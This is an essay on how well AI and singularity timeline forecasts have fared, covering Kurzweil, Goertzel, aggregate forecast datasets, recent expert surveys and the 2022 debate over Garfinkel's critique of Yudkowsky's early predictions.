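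This isn't quite fair to Kurzweil, who also writes that a machine with human-level intelligence "will necessarily soar past it" and that the cycle of self-improvement will keep accelerating. But he allows sixteen years for a billionfold increase, which is about thirty doublings. If the increase starts in 2029, intelligence has to double every six and a half months. That is about three times as fast as Moore's law but extremely slow compared with a takeoff that lasts hours.

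Kurzweil's method is weak because the trend may not measure what he is forecasting. His best-known graph shows milestones, from the origin of life to the computer, arriving at ever shorter intervals. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes it as merely a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale. People remember more milestones from recent times than from the distant past, so a similar list drawn up in 1900 would probably have shown history speeding up towards 1900. The graphs of computing power are much better evidence, but they don't show how much computing power a given ability requires. Kurzweil filled that gap by assuming that knowledge of how to write the software was also growing exponentially. According to AI Impacts, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed this in 2011, arguing that brain science and AI were progressing more slowly.

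Kurzweil has been less consistent about ageing. In 2009 he said that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty. In 2024 he made the weaker claim that by 2029 medicine would give diligent people back a year of life expectancy for every year that passed. In 2010 he rated his own predictions 86 percent accurate, though some outside estimates were much lower.

### How 2029 looks in late 2026

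Aaronson guessed in 2008 that human-level AI would take many more centuries or even millennia. Kurzweil's date looked eccentric by comparison but no longer does. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, reports that the head of OpenAI expects AI to pass that point by 2030 and that the heads of rival companies expect it sooner. They have a commercial interest in saying so, but the recent pace of progress gives them much better evidence than Kurzweil had in 1999.

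Whether Kurzweil is right will depend partly on which of his milestones one uses. Moravec thinks ChatGPT has already passed the Turing test. If so, Kurzweil's 1999 forecast came true early. Kurzweil's public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, which runs until 2029, uses a harder version of the test with two-hour interviews. Kurzweil's full definition, "everything that any human being can do", is harder still to meet. Today's systems exceed most people at mathematics and programming, but people still direct much of the research at the leading AI companies, and AI is far behind at physical work, as Moravec's vacuum cleaner suggests. With three years left, 2029 is a reasonable guess for AI that matches people at most work done on a computer, but an optimistic one for AI that meets the full definition.

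If Kurzweil is right about 2029, that will only modestly support his forecast for 2045. The merger of people and machines he predicts for that year requires devices that connect directly to the brain, and progress in language models is little evidence of when those will exist.

### Goertzel's ten years

Ben Goertzel gave his best-known date in a 2006 talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". At a conference three years later, he said that he now had just seven years left. The New Atlantis (2009), which covered his appearance, noted the caveat that it was ten years "if we really tried".

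The countdown is inconsistent with the caveat. If the ten years begin when people start trying, and nobody had started by 2009, then ten years were still left, not seven. If the effort had already begun in 2006, the forecast failed in 2016. The remark may have been a joke, but it shows how easily even the person who made a conditional forecast can start treating its date as unconditional.

Goertzel was later less specific about timing. He told Big Think that there was a lot of work to do before intelligence "explodes" but that this was "reasonably probable" in his lifetime. By March 2024 he was specific again. *Top Computer Scientist Thinks Super-Intelligent AI Could Be Here By 2029* (Felton, 2024) reports that he expected the singularity to follow soon after. His date has moved by at least thirteen years, from 2016 to 2029, but his view of takeoff seems to have changed little. He has consistently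 expected the hard work to come before machines can improve themselves, and rapid change to come after.

Goertzel also has not had a change of mind about safety like Yudkowsky's, so he had no moral reason to withdraw his early forecasts. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira introduces him as an optimist about superintelligence who wants to speed up its development and spread it among many groups.

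### Whether a conditional forecast can miss

Goertzel defends the 2006 talk by saying that nobody met its condition of really trying. Chace reports this view in *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, under the heading "We could have had AGI by now if we had tried". Goertzel may be right, but he didn't say how much money or how many researchers would count as really trying, so he can give the same defence after any number of years.

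A conditional forecast can be proved wrong if its author says in advance what would satisfy the condition. Moravec's 1974 version came closer to this by specifying ten years, a few billion dollars and a computer performing 10¹² operations a second. Nobody funded the project, so the forecast was never tested, but one of its premises can still be checked. The fastest supercomputer passed 10¹² operations a second by 1997, and no human-level AI followed. This is weak evidence against Moravec, because few AI researchers could use the machine, but it is more than a condition as vague as "if we really tried" can provide.

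AI companies have since spent vastly more than Moravec asked for. If the boom that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 counts as really trying, Goertzel's ten years run out in late 2032. He could object that the companies are taking the wrong approach. Since the late 1990s he has wanted to combine several kinds of AI that all contribute to one large store of knowledge, including evolutionary learning, in which programs compete and the best ones produce variants. If scaled-up language models do lead to superintelligence by 2032, that will support his claim that a decade of effort was enough, but not his claim to know which approach would work.

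Goertzel could have avoided much of this by also estimating how likely people were to try. Suppose that in 2006 he had put the chance of a serious effort at 20 percent, and the chance of success within ten years of such an effort at 70 percent. Then

chance of a singularity by 2016 through such an effort = 0.20 × 0.70 = 14 percent

If he had added a small chance of success without a special effort, this would have been an ordinary forecast that anyone could score in 2016, and its failure would not have been embarrassing. People who knew only the talk's title probably thought he was much more confident than that.

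## Studies of AI and singularity forecasts as a group

Each forecast discussed so far was one person's, and that person may have been early or late for reasons that don't apply to anyone else. Several researchers have collected dozens of AI forecasts and looked for patterns. Their data partly support one of the two best-known claims about such forecasts, that people always put AI about twenty years ahead. The data hardly support the other, that people date the singularity just before their own deaths.

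### Dates within a lifetime

Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, described the first pattern in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published in The Technium in 2007. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers and expected the technology to arrive in time for them. For a talk in 1993, she plotted the dates people had publicly predicted against the years they would turn seventy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later wrote that the two matched for every person. But Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

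Kelly and a researcher made a new list of singularity forecasts and found a much looser match. Half of the forecasts fell within the forecaster's lifetime, which Kelly had to assume would last 100 years. He proposed a law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that most of the favourable predictions people make about future technology fall within their own lifetimes.

Half of the predicted dates might fall within the forecasters' lifetimes even without any wishful thinking. This would happen if a group of fifty-year-olds spread their dates evenly over the next hundred years and all lived to 100.

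Kelly's list was also inaccurate. According to LessWrong readers who discussed it, Kelly gave 2005 as Yudkowsky's date. One reader objected that this was the low end of a range rather than an estimate. Another found a message in which Yudkowsky said 2005 was when he would like the singularity to occur. Both readers were right. Kelly's date for Bostrom, 2004, was a worse error. It may be Bostrom's earliest date for hardware to reach the lower estimate of the brain's power, but it was never his forecast for superintelligence.

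Correcting Yudkowsky's entry barely changes how well it fits Kelly's law. Yudkowsky turned 26 in 2005 and 41 in 2020. Both years are within a normal lifetime, as the law requires, but decades too early for the pattern Maes described.

Comparing forecasters by age is a better test of whether people put AI near the end of their own lives. If they do, thirty-year-olds should expect it in about fifty years and sixty-year-olds in about twenty. The figures in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* show almost no relation between age and predicted wait, with a correlation of −0.017. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) compared the dates of 55 forecasts with each forecaster's expected year of death. Only 12, or 22 percent, were within five years of it. If the gaps had been spread evenly over sixty years, about 17 percent would have fallen in that ten-year window.

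These tests use forecasts of human-level AI, which would not by itself save anyone from dying. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that wishful thinking could still affect forecasts of uploading or the singularity, the kind Maes and Kelly had in mind.

### Ninety-five forecasts and a misread column

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala took the forecasts they studied from a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had built for the Singularity Institute by searching the literature. It contained 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. If someone gave a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. If someone gave a year with a 50 percent probability, he used that year. If someone gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used it without adjustment.

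Reducing each range to its midpoint makes the forecasts comparable, but it loses what people said about their uncertainty. Yudkowsky's range of 2005 to 2020 becomes 2012, and Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017. Vinge's forecast would then have failed in 2017, although his own range runs until 2030. AI Impacts also noted that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" can be recorded as dates fifty years apart, though people probably mean much the same by them.

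Armstrong and Sotala found that the experts disagreed widely, and that their dates were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 forecasts they classed as expert, 21 (34 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts (39 percent). Dates spread evenly over the next fifty years would have put 20 percent in any ten-year band, so there is a cluster, but most forecasts lie outside it. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from everyone else's.

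Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that Armstrong and Sotala had misread their own spreadsheet. The published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. To separate experts from non-experts, they had used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. An AI researcher who gave an argument instead of relying on intuition could therefore count as a non-expert. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good were each in both groups. Goertzel, who builds AI systems, had an entry among the non-experts, while Bostrom, a philosopher, had one among the experts.

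Both authors accepted the correction. Sotala (2016) wrote in a post with the same title that he was embarrassed, and that Grace could find the error because he and his coauthor had made their data public. His post makes clear which conclusion to drop and what remains. However one divides the forecasters, 34 of the 95 forecasts still give dates 16 to 25 years ahead.

Armstrong and Sotala drew another conclusion from 15 forecasts that had already failed. These had predicted AI about as many years ahead as the rest, so they suspected that recent forecasts had the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. If there is still no AI by the end of 2010, six of the nine forecasts have failed: all three ten-year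 forecasts, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. The failures are mostly short because fewer of the longer forecasts have come due, even though people forecast in the same way throughout. Failed forecasts should therefore look different from the full set, and a close match suggests that forecasting habits have changed.

### Who makes the forecasts

AI Impacts cut the collection from 95 forecasts to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results and repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years. It then sorted the forecasters by field, separating people who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) from other AI researchers. The medians below come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, and the percentages are Armstrong's, contributed to Grace's post.

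| Group | Median year, forecasts since 2000 | Share 10 to 25 years ahead | Share over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The gap of almost twenty years between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is more reliable than the medians for futurists and "others", which come from only six forecasts each. AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they know something their colleagues don't. But people who expect general AI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it, and AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this probably makes experts' forecasts too early, perhaps by decades. Yudkowsky and Goertzel, for example, both set out to build the machine whose arrival they were predicting.

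Publication bias adds to the problem, because people who expect AI in ten years have a more exciting book to write than people who expect it in a hundred, who may never mention their view. Even a careful search can miss these longer forecasts. The original collection recorded Kurzweil's side of his bet with Mitchell Kapor as a forecast of AI by 2029 but left out Kapor's side. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* compares public statements with surveys and estimates that the effect is less than a decade.

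A poll from the early 1970s fits this explanation. The AI researcher Donald Michie asked computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. According to *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on Sotala's behalf, 17 of 63 chose twenty years or less and 26 chose more than fifty. By contrast, all six public forecasts from before 1980 in the AI Impacts collection put AI less than thirty years away.

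The collection is also biased toward a few sources. In a 2016 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser found that 18 of the 65 forecasts came from one tight-knit group of futurists who had met in the 1990s, many of them on the Extropians and SL4 lists. Another 23 came from a single series of interviews, and five from the first AI scientists. Contractors for Yudkowsky's institute did the searching, so they could easily find what its circle had written. Because the singularitarians made more than a quarter of the forecasts, we can't use this collection to ask whether they forecast worse than everybody else.

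Muehlhauser also looked up famous early forecasts in their original context and found some of the hype exaggerated. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years", but Minsky vehemently denied having said it. The same article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". I. J. Good, however, did make optimistic forecasts. In 1962 he guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, 16 years later, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, 24 years later, give or take ten years.

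### Always twenty years away

Good's forecasts were not unusual. From a chart of published forecasts and surveys, Muehlhauser judged by eye that the median date had moved back by about one year every year, always staying 10 to 50 years ahead. He suspected that people choose dates in this range when they have no idea, because ten years feels like the soonest they can respectably predict without a clear path to the technology, and more than fifty feels overconfident unless they can name a specific obstacle.

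Whether a forecaster is wrong to keep predicting the same wait depends on what they think is missing. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", work that mostly takes time and money, from "insight", a new idea that nobody can schedule. Suppose Ann said in 2000 that AI was twenty years away because she had a list of ten remaining tasks that would take two years each. By 2010, five of them should be finished and she should be saying ten years. If she still says twenty, either the work has stalled or she keeps adding tasks, and she should stop trusting her list.

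Tom thought that AI needed one big insight, with a 3.4 percent chance of turning up in any given year. That gives even odds within twenty years:

chance of no insight after t years = ½^(t/20)

This is the steady yearly chance mentioned earlier, so if the insight hasn't come by 2010, he can honestly say "twenty years" again.

How fast his expected wait should grow after that depends on how sure he is of the 3.4 percent. Suppose he thought at the start that 1 percent a year was equally likely. After ten years without AI, he should lower his probability for the faster rate from 50 percent to 44, which hardly changes his forecast. After sixty years, he should lower it to 19 percent and expect a much longer wait. A forecast of "still twenty years" is therefore weak evidence after one decade that someone isn't learning, and much stronger evidence after six.

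People who forecast from computing power claim to know the schedule, as Ann does, so the wait they predict should get shorter over time. Kurzweil's has shrunk from thirty years in 1999 to three now. Good's guess of 1978 is harder to classify, because he thought the main problem was to build or program a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that might take steady work, insight or both.

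Tom's defence also fails if he has learned something about how close the insight is. By 2023, many AI researchers seem to have thought they had learned something of this kind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 of them that year, in which they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A similar survey one year earlier had given 2060, so the wait had dropped from 38 years to 24.

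But the two surveys did not follow a fixed group of people. A group's forecast can change because different people answer. It can also stay the same even though every member learns. For example, if disappointed optimists stop publishing and new optimists replace them, the wait predicted in published forecasts will stay at about twenty years.

### Following the same people

One recent study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), does compare the same people's answers over time. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters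 of the participants changed their rating by no more than one point. Of the others, slightly more raised it than lowered it.

Most of these people changed their minds only a little during nine months of rapid progress, perhaps out of stubbornness or perhaps because they had expected it. One of their short-range forecasts suggests that they hadn't fully expected it. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 an AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported a model at 3.1 hours. The panel also forecast when AGI would arrive, assuming it arrives this century, and the median dates were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute has not yet reported how those dates change over time.

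For dates there is a smaller but longer record. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland lead the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the years by which each of them has given AGI a 50 percent chance:

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
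| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The number of years until the predicted date changed in both men's forecasts. Kokotajlo's fell from about 52 to less than four, then rose to five. Lifland often gave a reason that readers can check. In 2022 he moved his date earlier because he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and in July 2025 he moved it later, partly because he had corrected errors in the project's forecasting model.

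Some of the early shifts in Kokotajlo's forecasts may not reflect real changes in his views. The project inferred his 2070 date from a 30 percent chance he had given for 2040. His date then moved from about 2050 to 2030 during 2020, but the later figure was for a "point of no return", which he might have expected before AGI. The sample is also only two people, who work together and chose forecasting as a career.

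Newspapers repeated Kelly's mistake with this pair. In 2025 the project had called 2027 the most likely year. Several newspapers compared that year with a median from the project's newer model, and so overstated the delay. Both men's medians were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out.

In August 2026 the project moved its dates slightly earlier again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes one of the methods, which is to write a detailed scenario of the coming years and later measure how fast events are following it. The project judged that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario also predicted that China would consolidate its AI companies by mid-2026, which the project now counts as a miss. Yudkowsky could not have done much of this grading in 2001, because he named hardly any milestones between his paper design and the singularity.

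Since the same update, the project has forecast when AGI will arrive if developers go as fast as is technically feasible. Like Goertzel's condition, this one will make the dates harder to score, because anyone scoring them will have to judge how much of any delay governments caused.

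## How critics used the withdrawn forecasts

In June 2022, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, used Yudkowsky's forecasts from 1999 and 2001 as evidence in an argument about how far people should trust Yudkowsky now. His post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, appeared on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Yudkowsky had recently published his essay "Death with Dignity", which treated it as almost certain that AI would kill everyone. Garfinkel worried that many people, newcomers especially, were frightened because Yudkowsky believed this rather than because they had weighed his arguments. He advised them to give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had thought about AI risk for a long time.

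Garfinkel also took the risk seriously. He estimated a low-to-mid single-digit percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century, and called even that extremely high. But he thought that wrongly believing in near-certain doom would lead people to neglect other dangers, make them anxious, and make the movement look irrational.

### Six examples

Garfinkel gave six examples of what he considered overconfidence:

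- In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team's AI to surpass people between 2005 and 2020.
- In the 2008 debate with Hanson, he expected a few programmers with deep insights and little computing power to set off a sudden takeoff.
- By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50 percent, on arguments that Garfinkel thought had large gaps.
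- In the mid-2010s he relied on "coherence arguments", which try to infer how advanced AI will behave from theorems about rational choice.
- He had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

Garfinkel counted only the forecasts from 1999 and 2001 as clear misses. He called the next three disputable because judging them depends on criticisms that some researchers reject or on events still to come.

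In the heading of his second example, he says that Yudkowsky gave his team a substantial chance of building general AI before 2010. That is a fair reading, because if we draw the probability curve Yudkowsky described in October 2001 as a triangle that rises from 2005 to a peak in 2009 and falls to zero in 2020, about 40 percent of its area lies before 2010.

Garfinkel also quoted the Institute's documentation for its planned programming language, Flare, in which it promised concepts "that have never been seen before". More important for the later dispute, he quoted a recruitment page that he dated to about 2005, *So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer*. There Yudkowsky wrote that an unpublished theory, deeper than the one in "Levels of Organization", might let a project get by with fewer people, as long as they were brilliant. Yudkowsky disavowed his work up to 2002, but he was still very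 confident in a small team about three years later, if Garfinkel's date is right.

From these examples, Garfinkel inferred that Yudkowsky has some tendency to state dramatic views too confidently and hasn't visibly learned from the failures. Garfinkel knew about the blanket disavowal and the 2008 posts on early mistakes, but he read those posts as explaining why Yudkowsky took so long to worry about AI, not why his technological forecasts failed. The posts support this reading, since Yudkowsky never discusses the dates he had forecast in them.

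Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller survey would reflect better on Yudkowsky. He hadn't fully read some of the texts, and he thought there was about a 50 percent chance that he would want to correct something. He defended the selection by saying that Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes.

### Does a disavowal cancel a miss?

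Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, wrote the most forceful reply. He pointed out that about half of the examples were more than fifteen years old and came from a period that Yudkowsky had explicitly disavowed. He compared quoting Yudkowsky from 1999, when Yudkowsky was barely 20, to digging up someone's high-school essay on communism. At that age, Habryka had believed that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. He thought critics could embarrass Yudkowsky this way only because Yudkowsky had been virtuous enough to write his opinions down.

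If readers criticize people for their old forecasts but not those who never published any, cautious people will stop publishing. The Extropians archive is useful because members did not withhold their forecasts for this reason.

Habryka also defended the disputed examples. He agreed with Yudkowsky about coherence arguments and still expected sudden progress, so he thought Yudkowsky had no error to admit there. A critic can say that Yudkowsky is wrong, or that he has changed his mind and hidden it, but can't reasonably demand that he admit an error he doesn't believe he made. Garfinkel's sixth example is therefore much weaker, because it applies only to the two clear misses.

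Another commenter objected that disavowing an opinion doesn't erase a bad prediction from someone's track record. Habryka answered that the disavowal still matters, because we would trust Yudkowsky less if he said that he had merely been unlucky and would make the same forecast again from the same evidence. Both were right. A failed forecast stays on someone's record, but it is weaker evidence about their later forecasts if they have found and fixed the fault in their method.

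Garfinkel replied that this was exactly his question. He had looked for, but not found, a text in which Yudkowsky explained what he had learned from fearing nanotechnology for years or from expecting AI too soon. Habryka pointed to the 2021 dialogue, where Yudkowsky quotes his forecast from 1999. Habryka read this as a fairly plain admission that the young Yudkowsky had been really wrong and had not known about cognitive biases or the value of probability distributions.

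The dialogue was a useful find, but it is a weak answer to Garfinkel. In it, Yudkowsky treats the lack of a probability distribution as normal for 1999, but a commenter showed that the idea was already around, since Robin Hanson had written about betting on scientific theories in 1990 and about prediction markets in 1996. Habryka accepted that these dates were decent evidence for giving Yudkowsky less credit for his community's forecasting habits. The dates also make it harder to excuse him by saying that nobody had told him.

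Garfinkel rejected the comparison with a school essay, arguing that few people around the age of 20 decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone, help to found an organisation in response and spend years working for it. He also found the old prediction strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's current one, since both were unusual, confident claims that a new technology would soon destroy humanity.

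He is right that this was more than a passing opinion, but his account of the Institute's founding is a little too simple. By Yudkowsky's later account, he already wanted to hurry before he began to fear nanotechnology, and in 2000 he still largely believed that a superintelligence would be good. His current fear of AI contradicts that belief, so the two claims are similar only in how confident and dramatic they are.

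### How much the failed range should count

Habryka also thought Garfinkel had made the 2001 forecast sound too confident. The Institute had written that the range of 2005 to 2020 was "only a guess" and depended heavily on funding. Habryka didn't think it was crazy in 2001 to expect AI by 2020, because chips might have improved faster and more talented people might have gone into AI. He said the range sounded more like a 70 percent interval than a 90 percent one.

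This matters a good deal to how we score the miss. Suppose that an overconfident forecaster's ranges fail half the time, whatever confidence they state. A calibrated forecaster's 90 percent ranges fail one time in ten, and their 70 percent ranges fail three times in ten. So

90 percent range: 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, or 5 to 1 in favour of overconfidence

70 percent range: 0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 1.7, or 5 to 3 in favour of overconfidence

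A reader who began with even odds that the forecaster was overconfident should end up about 83 percent sure of it in the first case, but only about 63 percent sure in the second.

In October 2001, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that nine-tenths of the probability lay between 2005 and 2020, the same years that the Institute gave. His own number is the figure to use, because Habryka's 70 percent is a charitable guess about a sentence with no number in it. Yudkowsky was also 22 by then, a little older than Habryka's description of him as "freshman-aged" suggests.

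Adding the nanotechnology forecast makes the early record look worse. In the Plan, Yudkowsky gave a 95 percent chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020. By the same reasoning, that miss favours overconfidence 10 to 1. The two misses probably weren't independent, since slower technological progress than he expected may have caused both. The combined evidence is therefore stronger than 10 to 1 but weaker than the 50 to 1 we would get by multiplying the ratios.

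All of this concerns Yudkowsky as he was at about 20, and Garfinkel's readers wanted to know about him at 42. Let s be the probability that someone who is overconfident at 20 still is at 42, and suppose for simplicity that a calibrated person stays calibrated with the same probability. Then

chance of overconfidence now = (chance then × s) + (1 − chance then) × (1 − s)

If we use only the failed AI range, the chance at the time was 83 percent. The chance now is 70 percent if s is 80 percent, and 57 percent if s is 60 percent, which is hardly more than the even odds we started with. Habryka and Garfinkel disagree mostly about s. Habryka thinks people change a great deal after their early twenties, particularly if they disown their earlier views. Garfinkel said he knows many people in their early twenties and expects their current ways of thinking to predict their later ones, though their work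 should improve.

A page from about 2005 expressing the same confidence in a small team would be a reason to set s higher. Yudkowsky refused to give dates in later years, so he left few forecasts from that period to score, which makes s hard to estimate.

### The charge of cherry-picking

Habryka thought he could write an even more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism. He also objected to the title, which suggested a balanced study of how much to defer to Yudkowsky even though the post listed only negative examples.

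A critic who looks for misses will find some in almost any long record. A perfectly calibrated person who makes twenty independent forecasts at 90 percent confidence will get two wrong on average, and has about a 61 percent chance of getting at least two wrong. We therefore learn very little from a report of two failures unless we know how many forecasts the critic searched. An overconfident person whose forecasts fail half the time would have about ten failures, but we need the whole list to tell the two people apart.

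In the years up to 2002, though, Yudkowsky gave explicit date ranges and probabilities for the arrival of two technologies, AI and nanotechnology, and both ranges failed. Critics had few other forecasts from those years to choose from, so cherry-picking can't have distorted this part of the record much.

The objection is much stronger for the later decades. A fair list of his forecasts would include his lost bet on AlphaGo, which he expected to do worse than it did, his forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad, where he beat Christiano, and his view that Cotra's median date of around 2050 was too late. Dismissing that view in 2022 because he had once expected AI by 2020 would have been a mistake, since most forecasts have moved earlier. The old misses are evidence that he states his views too strongly, but they don't show whether his next forecast will be too early or too late.

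Garfinkel used old examples because forecasts about how a transformative technology will arrive take decades to test, so the old ones are often the only ones we can clearly judge right or wrong.

### Originality against calibration

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but thought Garfinkel had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In a comment on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he wrote that opening up a new subject is very different from forecasting the weather, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that people without embarrassing forecasts had mostly avoided them by never making big claims, often because they didn't have the early insights themselves.

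Ngo thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, rather than which probabilities to adopt, because there are so many possible ideas that finding the important ones is the hard part. The effective altruism movement had moved much closer to Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and Ngo considered this better evidence about him than anything on Garfinkel's list.

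He also thought that Garfinkel's way of scoring people would do harm if it spread. Some people state what they personally conclude from the arguments, while others first adjust their views towards everybody else's. The second group will look better calibrated, he argued, but if readers defer only to them, they will be deferring to people who defer to others, and nobody will listen to the people doing the thinking.

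Ngo proposed correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then still giving his views substantial weight. He illustrated this with a project whose value depends on whether Yudkowsky's main claims are right. Suppose that Yudkowsky thinks this 90 percent likely and every other researcher thinks it 10 percent likely. Halve Yudkowsky's figure for overconfidence and give it 30 percent of the weight:

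0.3 × (0.9 × 0.5) + 0.7 × 0.1 ≈ 0.2

Without giving Yudkowsky's views special weight, the answer is about 0.1. Including them makes the project look twice as valuable, but Ngo thought that a factor of two rarely changes a funding decision in so uncertain a field.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, called this a researcher's point of view. Someone who has to allocate money now needs actual probabilities. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99 percent. If that is right, preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity matters in only one future in 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. If the chance of doom is 50 percent, preventing the pandemic matters in half of all futures, or 5,000 times as many.

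Ngo and Shah reached such different answers because Ngo's project is valuable if Yudkowsky is right, while Shah's example, pandemic prevention, is valuable if he is wrong. Lowering the chance that Yudkowsky is right from 99 percent to 50 halves the expected value of Ngo's project. It also raises the chance that he is wrong from 1 percent to 50, which makes pandemic prevention fifty times as valuable. Calibration therefore matters little to someone choosing among AI safety projects that assume Yudkowsky is broadly right, but a great deal to someone choosing between AI safety and anything else.

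Ngo objected that it makes no sense to borrow a single number from Yudkowsky and ignore his other beliefs, including that most AI safety work will achieve little. Ngo preferred to ask what each serious worldview would recommend and divide resources among those worldviews. Shah found this reasonable but pointed out that somebody still has to choose the shares, and that a person's track record is one of the things that should affect them. Cutting a worldview's share from 50 percent to 30 moves a fifth of all the money. Ngo gave Yudkowsky's view about 15 or 20 percent.

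Garfinkel did not dispute that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but he denied that this made Yudkowsky's risk estimates better than those of other researchers. By 2022 Garfinkel's readers had already decided to take AI risk seriously, so their remaining question was how large the risk was.

In a later comment he added that the first person to take an idea seriously may not be the best judge of whether it is true, because that person may be attached to the idea and "one way to be early is to simply be excessively confident". He gave the theory that covid leaked from a laboratory as an example.

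In 2001 Yudkowsky was far ahead of most people in taking superintelligence seriously, but he was also far too sure that it would arrive by 2020. Others were early without choosing so narrow a range. Vinge made an equally startling claim in 1993, with a range that has not yet ended, and Bostrom later said that he had given only one side of his case. Ngo is right that people with new ideas deserve some tolerance for errors, but people could take the idea of a singularity seriously without putting 90 percent of their probability into a fifteen-year period.

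### What Garfinkel conceded and kept

Garfinkel later wrote a long comment about what he thought his post had got right and wrong. His largest concession was that it was fair to say his main conclusion lacked support. He had given two reasons to defer to Yudkowsky despite his record, namely his long experience with the subject and his role in inventing the arguments, but had done little to weigh them against that record. Garfinkel thought he should either have defended the conclusion properly or presented the post as "some evidence about the reliability of Yudkowsky's risk estimates".

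He also explained that the examples came from his reading a few years earlier, when he went through many old papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions to learn the history of the field. That reading left him with the impression that a dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. He planned to say so in the post and chose the first examples that came to mind. He then realised he couldn't be sure that these were Yudkowsky's main guiding beliefs, or that a longer search wouldn't turn up better examples, so he dropped the claim and labelled the examples as cherry-picked.

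Garfinkel formed his impression of a pattern across Yudkowsky's whole career from a lot of reading, and his six examples therefore don't establish it. The pattern is well supported for the years before 2003 and less so after that.

He would also have changed two of the disputed examples. In the one about takeoff, he would have claimed only that nobody in the early or mid-2000s had good enough arguments to be very confident of a fast takeoff. He would have added caveats to the one about coherence arguments or left it out, because commenters had shown him a more favourable reading of Yudkowsky.

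He still thought that Yudkowsky's record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions, and that people should publicly discuss the records of influential thinkers. He also maintained that Yudkowsky's influence, which he considered probably very positive so far, is irrelevant to how accurate Yudkowsky is. He imagined that Yudkowsky had never published anything and that a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads. Yudkowsky would then have had no influence, he argued, but people would have just as much reason to trust his judgement.

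### Later uses of the old record

People kept citing Garfinkel's post, mostly when arguing about Yudkowsky's general reliability. "Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong" linked to it in August 2023. Readers' votes gave that article 46 points on the effective altruism forum and −14 on LessWrong. Thorstad's blog, Reflective Altruism, linked to Garfinkel's post in December 2025, in the first part of a series on how people form and justify beliefs. In January 2026 a commenter cited it under a post about an OpenAI model's poor score on a reasoning test.

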